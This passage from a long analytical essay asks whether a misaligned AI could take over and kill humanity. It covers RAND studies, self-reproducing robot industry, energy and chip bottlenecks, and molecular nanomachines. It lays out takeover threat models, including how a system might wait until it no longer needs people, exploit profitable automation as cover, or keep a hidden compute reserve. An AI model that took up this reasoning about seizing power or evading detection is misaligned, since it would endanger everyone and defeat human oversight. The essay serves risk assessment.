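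In the comments on the post, a critic accused the Observatory of moving the goalposts and asked for a concrete strategy that would kill everyone. A defender answered that a ruler can order part of a population to kill the rest, even with simple technology, as many genocides have shown. He added that the system's control would probably be permanent, so it could have billions of years to act.

Human killers couldn't kill everyone, because the last of them would still be alive. But a ruler with enough time wouldn't need killers. If it limited every woman to one child, each generation would be about half the size of the one before, and 8.3 billion people would dwindle to one in 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. This would work only if the ruler wanted people gone and no group escaped its control during that time. Still, we can infer little about what a permanent ruler could do from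 the difficulty of killing 99.9999 percent of people in one attack.

The Observatory's argument is also much harder to test than RAND's. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be open to disproof. Anyone can check whether there are enough warheads to cover the world's farmland, but the Observatory's claim can't be checked because it allows for any means over any length of time. The Observatory admits that calculations would do little to settle whether its scenario is right, which it calls an "inherently frustrating" feature of the subject.

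RAND's numbers still give good reason to doubt that a single attack with existing weapons would kill everyone. The Observatory is right that they don't cover what a system could do if it stayed in power afterwards. But the Observatory assumes that the system takes over, and says little about how it would hold on to power while it needed people to keep its computers running.

### Whether people could take control back

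Much of the later work concerns takeover rather than killing. In *Infinite Potential* (2025), Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues including Vermeer describe four exercises in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) describes a later RAND analysis of three last-resort responses to a catastrophic loss of control. One is a "hunter-killer" AI designed to destroy the rogue system. Against a superintelligence, the hunter would presumably have to be nearly as capable as its target, and people would have to be able to trust it.

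Another RAND paper expressed optimism that engineers could design practical safeguards to protect American infrastructure from a superintelligence. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* replies that this would be a remarkable achievement if it worked. The safeguards would protect people from a misaligned system, and also from an obedient one controlled by a criminal, a hostile state or a company trying to seize power. Premise 1 would no longer need to be false, because a system that wanted to take over would be unable to.

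Two 2026 works continue the search for better ways to study the danger, but neither identifies an existing weapon that could kill everyone by itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes between extinction, irreversible collapse and the permanent loss of human power, and examines why safeguards or recovery might fail in each case. It considers several routes, including ones that involve human misuse and dependence on AI, and gives no probability of extinction. In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues, including Moon from the 2025 study, derive three indicators of risk from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems.

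How long a takeover lasted would depend partly on who maintained the infrastructure the system needed. People who maintain power lines, deliver fuel and repair cooling systems can strike, sabotage the equipment or leave. A system that relied on them would have to keep many of them alive and fairly cooperative, perhaps for decades, and could not risk releasing a plague that might kill them too. Once machines could do those jobs and build their own replacements, the system would no longer have that reason for restraint, and people would lose their easiest means of stopping it.

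## How fast automated factories could reproduce themselves

Machines that could do all those jobs and build their own replacements would make up the *self-reproducing industry* that premise 4 requires. Machines would have to do all the work, but factories could still specialize as they do now, with one making motors and another the steel for them. No single robot would have to be able to copy itself. The industry's doubling time matters for premises 4 and 5 because it affects how long a misaligned system would have to rely on people and how soon its industry could reach planetary limits.

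The supply of workers currently limits industrial growth, since a company that orders a thousand more lathes can't also order a thousand machinists to run them. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) points out that extra factories would have no one to staff them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest only replaces worn-out equipment. Binder is a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, and he thinks it could also operate robots. Factories could then build their own robot workers, and most output could go into building more factories.

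### From human hands to robot factories

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar described how this growth might begin in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note they call rough. They expect AI systems to direct human workers at first, then robots to take over the physical work, and eventually machines on the scale of molecules to replace ordinary robots.

Directing human workers would take little new equipment. Workers could wear phones that let an AI system watch and advise them, and the system could also plan production for whole industries. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers would double as people left office jobs. Multiplying these gives twelve, which they round to ten. The factor of three looks too high, because it assumes that average firms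 could catch up with the best. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's 2026 essay series, management, research, computing and education explain only about a third of the differences in productivity between factories. The rest comes from prices, location and measurement errors, which better management wouldn't change.

This gain happens only once, whatever its size, because people can only work so efficiently. Robots could keep multiplying, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate their initial doubling time in two ways. The first compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturers added value equal to about 48 percent of their physical capital. If all of that value had been new factories and machines, the capital would have doubled in about two years. This estimate ignores the cost of labour, but they think automated factories could more than make up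 for that by running day and night. They guess that AI management could make doubling two to four times faster, so that it takes a year or less.

The other estimate assumes a humanoid robot that replaces manual workers earning $40,000 a year. It works three times as many hours as a person and is twice as productive per hour, so it does $240,000 worth of work a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made the robot, because the factory's owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. An industry that doubled in five months would also have to double its factories in that time, building each one in weeks instead of a year or two. Allowing for this lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years. Cheap AI engineers and managers might shorten it to about one year.

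The two estimates agree, but this is weak evidence because both depend on guesses about how much AI management would help. Davidson and Hadshar also vary between "on the order of a year" and "a few years". For comparison, the world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two years.

They expect later doublings to be faster, because manufacturers find cheaper ways to make things as they make more of them. Across the whole economy, production has had to double about three times for costs to halve. If robots followed that pattern, and the first three doublings took a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each:

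```
3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + ... = 6 years
```

The total never passes six years, however many doublings it includes. The number of robots would therefore become infinite in six years if the pattern held, so it has to break down somewhere. Davidson and Hadshar suggest a limit of days or weeks for the robots' doubling time, because rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. When they extrapolate different learning curves over a billionfold increase in robots, the final doubling time ranges from a few days to less than a second. Less than a second is absurd, which is a good reason not to trust the method so far beyond its data. They also concede that one type of machine that improved slowly could hold back everything else.

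### The Von Neumann growth rate

Davidson and Hadshar treated physical capital as a single quantity. Binder looked at each industry separately, using *input-output tables*, which record what every industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, records how much electricity, ore and machining go into the metal. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His prediction was right to within a couple of percentage points. Binder used the American tables for 2017, the latest full set, together with records of the buildings and equipment that each industry owns.

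The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. This *Von Neumann growth rate* is easiest to understand with a single industry. Suppose that factories worth $100 million produce $120 million worth of machines and materials a year. They use up $50 million worth in the process, and replacing worn-out equipment takes another $10 million. The remaining $60 million can become new factories:

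```
growth rate   = (120 - 50 - 10) / 100 = 0.6 a year
doubling time = 0.69 / 0.6            = 1.2 years
```

The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. The real calculation covers 398 industries, which must all grow at the same rate so that none runs short of what another makes:

```
(1 - A - D) x = g B x

x = output of each industry
A = goods an industry uses up, per dollar of output
D = goods that replace its worn-out capital, per dollar of output
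B = capital it needs, per dollar of output
g = growth rate
```

A, B and D are tables with a row for each kind of good and a column for each industry, and 1 is the table that leaves x unchanged. The solution gives the highest possible growth rate and the mix of industries that can sustain it. That mix has much more machinery, metal production and construction than today's economy, and far fewer consumer services.

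Binder keeps the production methods of 2017 and replaces only the workers. He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does $30 worth of work an hour around the clock, so it pays for itself in six weeks. For the robots' minds, he takes Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for one brain. A server with eight GPUs, which costs about $425,000 including its share of the data centre, could then replace 130 people working ordinary hours, and would earn back its cost in about 17 days. His main results are:

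| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Present factory hours, free labour | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| Present hours, with the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| Emergency hours, with the cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Same, with costlier mining and construction delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Same, with nearly half of output going to consumers | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

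"Emergency hours" are the hours manufacturers tell the Census Bureau they could sustain in a national emergency. The cost of robots and computing makes little difference because most of the capital is in the factories. Even if both cost ten times as much, the economy would double in just over two years at present hours. Tables for other rich countries give similar results. The last row describes an economy that still serves people. A misaligned system that had taken control would have no customers, so the second-to-last row is a better guide to how fast its industry could grow with these methods.

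A system could also speed up growth without inventing anything, by choosing production methods that suit cheap labour. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that this would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. Factories without people need no offices, payroll departments or vehicles with driver's cabs. Machines could be cheaper and less durable, since an economy that doubles every year grows a billionfold in the thirty years that some machines now last. Older methods might also become useful again, because an automated economy is short of machinery, and a steel mill of 1947 needed less of it per tonne of steel than a modern mill, though more workers. American industry has since moved towards more machinery and fewer workers, and its Von Neumann growth rate has more than halved. Binder is confident about the savings on offices and the like, but much less so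 about how much cheaper engineers could make the machines.

An engineer who commented on the series had made a cruder estimate for a machine shop that builds copies of itself. He got a doubling time of about five weeks by assuming that everything was a fifth of its normal size, because many industrial processes speed up in proportion as equipment shrinks. He named ovens and electric motors among the exceptions. The small shops would eventually have to build full-sized equipment, and he did not work out how much of their capacity this would take.

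### Ore, fuel and construction time

Rapid growth would use up the best ores first. Copper is probably the metal that matters most. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would take about that much more, roughly 800 million tonnes. Mined ore contained about 2 percent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 percent now. After one doubling of the economy, it would contain about 0.37 percent, and mines would need about a third more equipment for each tonne of metal. For an economy ten times today's size, the ore would contain 0.15 percent, and mines would need more than three times as much equipment per tonne. Below about 0.1 percent, the copper is held inside ordinary rock minerals and might take 100 to 1,000 times more energy to extract.

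Binder estimates that costlier metals would lower the growth rate only from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year over the first several doublings. Mining is a small part of the economy, iron ore is plentiful, and engineers could replace much of the copper with aluminium. In the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, a defender of fast growth claimed that resource shortages had never capped economic growth, and another reader replied that people spent most of history at the limit of what their land could support. Binder's analysis of individual metals is a better argument than either, but we can infer little from it about growth beyond a factor of ten.

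Oil would run short much sooner. People have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and building an economy five times as large would take more than what remains. Coal would last far longer, but burning so much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. An economy that avoided this would need solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, which require more capital for the same amount of energy. Binder estimates that at today's production costs the doubling time would then be closer to two years than one. A misaligned system would have less reason to protect the climate, so it might burn coal to grow faster.

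Construction time is another delay. A half-built factory produces nothing, and Binder uses a simple formula to explain why this matters more in a fast-growing economy:

```
g = a x e^(-g x T)

g = actual growth rate
a = growth rate if new factories started work at once
T = delay before they start work, in years
```

If a is 0.8 and the delay is six months, g is 0.59, and the doubling time rises from about ten months to fourteen. Suppose better machines then multiplied a by ten, to 8. The economy would grow only four times as fast, doubling every three and a half months, because each factory would still take six months to start work. As with Amdahl's law, the delay matters more as everything else speeds up. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could cut this to three to six months.

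### The first few years

A doubling time of about a year applies only once the economy has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes too few machine tools and has hardly any autonomous robots. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity production takes about four years to double and then two more to double again. The number of robots rises from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. Epoch AI separately studied the supply chains and found that manufacturers might make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged, which suggests that Binder's numbers for the early years are at least possible.

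In a simpler version of the model, cutting outside investment by a factor of 130 delays the doubling of total output by only about seven years. Investors put a fixed share of national income into autonomous factories each year, and the factories reinvest everything they make. If the share is 13 percent, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, output doubles in about five years. If it is 0.1 percent, doubling takes about twelve years. A misaligned system therefore wouldn't need to control a whole economy to begin, but a small start would give people more time to notice what it was doing.

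Binder's main model keeps everyone's consumption at or above its present level. A system that didn't care about living standards could take the steel, electricity and machinery that now serve consumers, and its industry might grow faster at first. But much of the property it could take is houses, shops and hospitals, which are of little use for making machines.

### How fast energy alone would let industry grow

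Even with better technology, energy would limit the doubling time. The *energy payback time* of a power source is the time it needs to produce as much energy as went into building it. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 megajoules a day, so its energy payback time is ten days. A hundred panels would produce 1,000 megajoules a day, enough to build ten more. Even if energy were the only limit, the number of panels could grow by at most 10 percent a day, doubling in about a week.

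Present-day solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to last 25 years outdoors. In an industry that doubles every few months, a panel needs to last only long enough to help build its successors. With help from the AI model Claude Opus 4.7, Binder therefore designed a system to last one year. Its panels are plastic films weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots would unroll and staple to the ground. Each film contains two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, and each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The panels would deliver about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night.

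Other parts of the system take more energy to build than the panels do. The design stores power for the night in batteries that use iron and air, and carries it 1,000 kilometres on aluminium lines. For each watt delivered, building the system takes:

```
panels                     0.15 megajoules
cables and power lines     0.57
batteries                  0.17
total                      0.90 megajoules (after rounding)

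900,000 joules / 1 watt = 900,000 seconds = 10.4 days
```

The factories that make all this take energy to build as well. In a slow-growing economy, a factory spreads that cost over decades of output. When growth is fast, most factories are new and have produced little, so each panel and cable must carry a larger share of it. The payback time therefore rises with the growth rate g, measured here per day:

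```
1/g = 10.4 + 154 x g
g   = 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days
```

Allowing for the time to process materials and build the factories lengthens the doubling time to 16 days. Binder's other versions, with and without batteries or long power lines, have doubling times between about ten days and a month, even if materials spend up to twelve days in transit between steps.

These doubling times are limits set by energy alone, not forecasts. Nobody has built the system, and its design requires one battery catalyst to last a year, but that catalyst has so far worked for only hundreds of hours. At around 100 terawatts, a few doublings beyond the world's current power supply, the panels would also need more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain, though a different design might not need caesium.

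Other industries would hold growth back well before it reached two weeks per doubling. In a version of Binder's tables that assumes existing production methods without offices and other overheads for human workers, the economy can grow at a rate of 1.15 a year. Making all energy free would raise that rate only to about 1.5, a doubling every five and a half months, because industries such as machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Doubling in weeks would require radically better ways to make almost everything.

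### Chips and complex machines

Input-output tables can miss a bottleneck inside an industry because they combine all its firms. A reader raised this problem in a comment on the first essay in Binder's series, suggesting that production of the most advanced chips might be very hard to double every year. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chip-making accounts for only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that the industry could make up for slow construction by building more plants at once. He admitted that he hadn't investigated this in detail and that the bottleneck could be hidden within a broader category. The reader doubted that extra money could expand such a complex industry so quickly, and suggested that a shortage might appear after four doublings even if it didn't appear after one.

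The supply of chipmaking machines could seriously limit how fast automated factories reproduce. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns on chips, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes them. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* reports that ASML produces about 65 a year and takes 12 to 18 months to deliver one. Four doublings would require more than 1,000 a year, and ASML's specialised suppliers would have to expand just as fast. The essay assumes that AI can do all the office work but has no humanoid robots, so its argument applies best to the early years of an industrial explosion.

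The number of chips an automated economy needs also depends on how much computing a robot's mind takes. Binder concedes that chips could slow growth considerably if the computing for AI were a thousand times more expensive than he assumes, though he expects the cost to fall quickly. He also finds the supply chains for robots, vehicles and chips harder to reason about than those for steel or solar film. His doubling time of about a year is therefore well supported for heavy industry, but less certain for the most complicated machines that heavy industry depends on.

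Robots might be unable to do a few essential tasks. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. This works only while people are alive and willing to help. If a system had killed everyone, a single essential task that it couldn't do might stop production entirely.

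### Whether anyone would build it

Vasco Grilo made a broader objection on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder. He thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. In the comments, he guessed that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is about one in ten million. His objection would be strong if Binder's doubling time were a forecast, because Binder assumes that AI has already automated labour, and someone would still have to choose to reinvest on such a scale. It weakens premise 4 less, because the argument already starts from a very capable system that has its own reasons to expand.

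Governments could forbid or limit automated industry. Binder expects regulation to slow it but doubts that anything would stop it for good, because a country that allowed it would soon be much richer and better armed than one that banned it. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* suggests that China and the Gulf states may be well placed, since they combine strong industry with looser rules. If competition worked this way, a misaligned system might never have to build an industrial base in secret, because people would build one and put AI in charge of it to save money.

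That would require much better robots than those of 2026. Current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and language models can fly drones and control robot arms. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. As of 2025, manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total. Binder's attempts to automate his own desk job have failed.

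Binder believes that robot hardware is already good enough and that the missing part is control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, but engineers had to program every movement in advance. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. These examples are a good reply to Brooks's complaint that robots can do "pathetically little", because they suggest that better control would make existing robots far more useful. But human technicians maintained all those machines, whereas a self-reproducing industry would have to repair its own robots, including the ones that do the repairs.

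### Why a system might have to wait

The need for repairs also means that a hostile system could attack too early. AI Impacts discusses Yudkowsky's remark that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth suddenly falling over dead. If everyone died today, the power plants would soon stop, and the AI system would stop with them. GPUs last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes a global supply chain that depends on a few companies at each step. Much of the necessary knowledge is also *tacit*, meaning that engineers learn it through practice and apprenticeship and have never written it down.

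A superintelligence might be able to work all this out for itself, but AI Impacts argues that it would have to test its skills first or stake its whole future on untested ones. People would notice an AI system practising chip-making or running its own power grid much more easily than they would discover that it was lying about its aims. It might persuade or force skilled workers to help, but it would need help from a great many people in different countries. A system with no long-term goals might have no reason to protect itself, but it would also have less reason to seize resources.

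One reader complained that AI Impacts had not tried to solve the problem from the AI system's point of view and so had missed obvious ways around parts of it. The reader agreed that the system would need people for some time, and thought the interesting question was how long. The system might need much less than a whole industrial economy to survive. Three thousand copies, at 680 watts each, would draw about two megawatts, which a solar farm with batteries could supply. A system that ran only a few of its chips at a time and kept the rest as spares might last for decades without a chip plant, if the stored chips still worked and robots could repair everything else. It could use that time to learn what the engineers had known, although it might be unable to replace any machine it failed to repair.

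Experts disagree about when AI systems could manage without people. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, thinks AI systems could plausibly survive and grow indefinitely on their own within five to ten years (*Self-sufficient AI*, 2026). The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues in Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* that this might never happen, and the two discuss tacit knowledge and the weaknesses of today's robots. A superintelligence could probably solve some of these problems sooner than today's engineers will, but it would still have to build the robots and test them.

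If a system with long-term aims waited until it could manage without people, extinction would come years after the first superintelligence, and people could use that time to discover those aims. AI Impacts assumes that people would be alarmed to see AI systems running mines, power stations and chip plants, but they might see only a profitable investment. Their companies would then openly run the tests the system needed. People could protect themselves by keeping some essential work in human hands, but this would cost money, and competitors might not do the same. The wait would be much shorter if molecular machines could replace most of the mines and factories.

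## Molecular machines and engineered organisms

Microscopic machines that copied themselves from air, water and sunlight would need no mines, power lines or visible factories. Their number might double in hours or days, while robot factories would take months or a year to double. The fastest extinction scenarios depend on such machines, because a superintelligence that had them could skip most of the years in which it would otherwise need people. People might also get no warning.

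### What living things can and cannot do

Life proves that fast self-reproduction from common materials is possible. The fastest bacteria divide every 15 to 20 minutes, and the fastest algae double every couple of hours in good conditions. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram. If one divided every 20 minutes and all its descendants did the same, they would outweigh all life on Earth in a day and a half:

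```
10^-15 kilograms x 2^102   = 5 x 10^15 kilograms
102 doublings x 20 minutes = 34 hours
```

Real bacteria run out of food long before that, and they also run out of particular elements. *Grey goo is unlikely*, an essay on the engineering problems of self-copying machines, points out that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. Any replicator that contained a rare element would have the same problem outside a laboratory.

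Fast growth also isn't enough to replace an industry. Binder notes that algae can't generate electricity, hold a large structure steady or send energy over long distances, so nothing like them could power an economy. Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence would need its own manufacturing before it killed the people who run its computers, so he imagines it redesigning algae to build computing hardware as well as copies of themselves.

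### Drexler's assemblers and Smalley's objections

The idea of building such machines from scratch comes mostly from the engineer K. Eric Drexler. In his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), he proposed *molecular assemblers*, devices that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded where the designer wanted. In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid or gas collide at random. Drexler's method is a form of *atomically precise manufacturing*, building objects by placing atoms or molecules in chosen positions.

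Small machines can work very fast because their parts travel short distances. Drexler argues that a moving part a million times smaller can repeat its motion a million times as often. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) estimated that the simplest free-living replicator would contain about 70 million atoms. Its arms would place about a million molecules a second, so it could copy itself in roughly 100 seconds, about ten times faster than any bacterium. Drexler had warned in 1986 that tough artificial "bacteria" might reduce the biosphere to dust within days, a threat his book called the *grey goo* problem.

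Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought molecular assemblers were physically impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the letters in which he and Drexler argued about it. Smalley had written that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, but that the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and the atoms would stick to them.

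Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. He wanted to position whole molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together. He argued that enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that build proteins) do precise chemistry without fingers, so assemblers could too. Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, and that chemistry in water can't make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. Drexler said his factories would use tiny computer-controlled conveyors and arms instead of enzymes, and that these would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart.

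Smalley objected more persuasively in his last letter that pushing two molecules together does cause a reaction, but usually not the one you want. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

Drexler won the argument about fingers, and probably the one about water. *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, published by the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, reports that he wrote in 2004 that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water. Chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in nearly dry solvents. But Drexler answered the point about the short list with calculations, and only a working reaction could have settled it.

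A few years later, the National Research Council, which advises the American government, noted in *A Matter of Size* (2006) that manufacturers already use self-assembly every day, for example when they let metals crystallise. But according to Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the council found that errors become more likely as the product becomes more complex, and that nobody had made complex devices this way. The council thought that biological machinery working outside cells could be a model for future factories, but that the reliability of those factories would be very hard to predict.

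The machine Drexler defended in 2003 was also much less frightening than the one he had warned about in 1986. It was a desktop-sized factory, with no roaming swarms. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes one that takes in natural gas, propane or acetylene and needs electricity and cooling, so it couldn't survive on what it found in the wild. A replicator that ate plants would have to find its food, digest thousands of substances and withstand the weather. Freitas thinks designing one would take a long, deliberate effort and that one is very unlikely to arise by accident. A superintelligence could make that effort but might not need to, because if a desktop factory could make chips, robots and more desktop factories, it would meet most of premise 4's requirements.

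### What experimenters have built

Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle led the main attempt to build a nanofactory, beginning their collaboration in the early 2000s. They hoped to be assembling large numbers of molecular structures in parallel by 2023 and to have nanofactories on sale by 2030. Titotal, the pseudonymous computational physicist who wrote the reply about the falling apple, traces what happened instead in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023).

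The collaboration wanted to build with diamond because it is so stiff. A first step was to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At that scale a tool can't grip the atoms, so it has to bond to them chemically, bond them to the surface, and then pull away without them. In one of the collaboration's simulations, the atoms attached to the surface easily, but when the tool pulled away, taking them back with it needed less energy than leaving them. A tool tipped with germanium failed four times out of five, and one tipped with silicon failed every time. A later paper claimed that the germanium tool succeeded every time in a better simulation, which titotal found hard to believe. The simulations also suggested that two tools could fuse if they touched.

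Only one experimental group joined the project. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, began work on diamond in 2008 and gave up after ten months, having obtained only a few blurred images of the surface. The microscope's tip was part of the problem. If it loses its shape on silicon, an experimenter can restore it by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the group had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. They switched to silicon, where they flipped a tiny mechanical switch. The larger collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing a single carbon atom on diamond.

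Other methods have worked better, though none is close to a machine that builds copies of itself:

- In 1990, researchers at IBM slid xenon atoms across a surface to spell the company's initials.
- In 2003, another team moved chosen silicon atoms using mechanical force alone.
- A British team made a molecular arm that picks up a smaller molecule, carries it across and releases it. Changes in the acidity of the liquid drive the arm.
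- Biologists fold DNA into boxes, flasks and simple robots, and one team used such a robot against tumours in mice.
- In 2025, the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing reported an 11-qubit processor that uses individual phosphorus atoms placed in silicon.

Moriarty told titotal in 2023 that nobody had yet assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe, because picking an atom up and putting it down is much harder than pushing it along a surface. The Australian processor is useful and very precise, but its makers arrange atoms in a thin layer and bury them under more silicon, which is far from building moving parts.

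Titotal guessed that nanofactories are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all. Enthusiasts have been too optimistic before, as when Yudkowsky predicted in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. But several readers objected that Titotal described the difficulties human researchers face and hardly discussed what a superintelligence could do. Titotal had explicitly set aside an intelligence explosion and looked only about a decade ahead, so the 60-year estimate is of little use in judging premise 4.

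The diamond project failed because of damaged tips and badly prepared surfaces, neither of which the theorists had foreseen. One reader argued that a superintelligence might find a shortcut, as AlphaFold did for proteins. But AlphaFold depended on decades of measurements, and no similar record exists for placing atoms on diamond. A superintelligence would need a laboratory to create one. It could also avoid diamond. In his 2003 letters, Drexler proposed starting with molecular machines that assemble themselves in liquid and using them to build better ones, and Yudkowsky's scenarios start with proteins for the same reason. Titotal doubts that a wobbling biological arm would hold a tool more steadily than a microscope does.

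### Whether stronger bonds would beat biology

Yudkowsky thinks the designs of living things could be enormously improved. His best-known scenario involves "diamondoid bacteria", a phrase he apparently invented. These bacteria would copy themselves using sunlight and the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. They would spread on the wind, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment.

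Yudkowsky's argument is about chemical bonds. Covalent bonds, in which two atoms share electrons, usually take hundreds of kilojoules per mole to break (a mole is a fixed, very large number). A protein is a chain of covalently bonded atoms that folds into a shape, and much weaker forces hold most of the folds in place. Hydrogen bonds take around 10 kilojoules per mole to break, and van der Waals forces, the weakest, take from under 1 to about 4. He compares them to static cling. Machines held together by covalent bonds throughout, as diamond is, would be far stronger.

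He argues that evolution could have missed such designs because it changes one thing at a time and each change has to be useful. A wheel and a bearing are useless without each other. A designer can add both at once, but evolution has produced freely turning wheels only a few times.

Titotal complained that Yudkowsky had repeatedly contrasted proteins with covalently bonded materials, although the chain in every protein is covalent and some proteins also have covalent links between their folds. This was a fair correction of Yudkowsky's wording, but it weakens his argument less, because a material usually breaks at its weakest links, and Yudkowsky replied that he had meant those.

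A more fundamental objection is that proteins need weak bonds to work. An enzyme holds two molecules lightly, helps them react and releases the result, whereas the diamond tool's problem was that it couldn't let go. An organic chemist who checked titotal's post added that a cell can break a damaged protein into its parts and reuse them, while a broken piece of diamond would have to be taken apart almost atom by atom.

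The gain in strength might also be smaller than the difference in bond strength. Natural diamond is hard but shatters easily, and bone can be tougher. A physicist in the same debate expected the best possible carbon composites to outperform bone, teeth or spider silk by less than a factor of ten, although the bonds differ by much more than that. Even a threefold advantage could matter when a machine competes with a cell, but stronger parts don't make the machine copy itself faster, and the speed of copying matters more for premise 4.

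Yudkowsky's airborne machines might copy themselves no faster than living things do. Freitas considered very similar replicators, which would live on air and sunlight, and estimated that one a thousandth of a millimetre across would take about 10,000 seconds (just under three hours) to copy itself, slightly slower than the fastest algae. A machine a tenth as wide might take 1,000 seconds. Both would have to consist almost entirely of the four elements Yudkowsky names, because the air contains hardly any silicon or sulphur. Freitas thought building them this way would be very difficult.

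### Why fast replicators run hot

Freitas's paper is mainly about *ecophagy*, his word for replicators consuming the biosphere. Plants and animals would supply carbon and energy. The descendants of one replicator could use up all the carbon in living things in about two hours if each copy took 100 seconds and they had unlimited food within reach. He then worked out what would slow them down.

Heat matters most. Rearranging strong bonds wastes energy, and Freitas took from Drexler an estimate of about 100 megajoules for every kilogram built. By comparison, photosynthesis spends about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon it captures. The Earth can lose the heat only by getting warmer and radiating more of it into space. If the replicators are to warm the planet by no more than 4 °C, a simplified version of his calculation is:

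```
heat released       = 5 x 10^15 kilograms x 10^8 joules = 5 x 10^23 joules
extra heat radiated = about 10^16 watts
time                = 5 x 10^7 seconds, or about 20 months
```

The extra 10^16 watts is about 500 times as much power as humanity uses. Faster replicators would release the same heat in less time, so the planet would get hotter:

| Average warming | At 100 megajoules per kilogram | At 10 | At 0.1 |
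|---|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 19 °C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 39 °C | 7 weeks | 5 days | 1 hour |
| 92 °C (water boils) | 2 weeks | 1.5 days | 20 minutes |

The last column uses the lowest figure Drexler thinks is theoretically possible. Freitas knew of no design that came close to it, and thought machines able to digest every kind of plant and animal would be among the least efficient.

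Freitas concludes that people could detect ecophagy, the consumption of living matter by self-replicating machines, early because even a small colony would release detectable heat. Land carries about 10 kilograms of living matter per square metre. A colony that converted all of it in 100 seconds would release ten million watts per square metre, about ten thousand times the intensity of noon sunlight, and would ignite the matter it was consuming. Replicators that worked slowly could escape detection, but plants would grow back. Freitas estimates that replicators would have to consume between 0.4 and 10 percent of all living matter a year to outpace regrowth. Even at the lower rate, they would release about three times as much heat as all human energy use.

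Replicators would face other delays too. The designs of the time contained up to 41 times more sulphur, by weight, than living things do, so a replicator might spend most of its life collecting it. Replicators carried by the wind would take about a month to spread around the world from a single starting point, though more starting points would shorten this.

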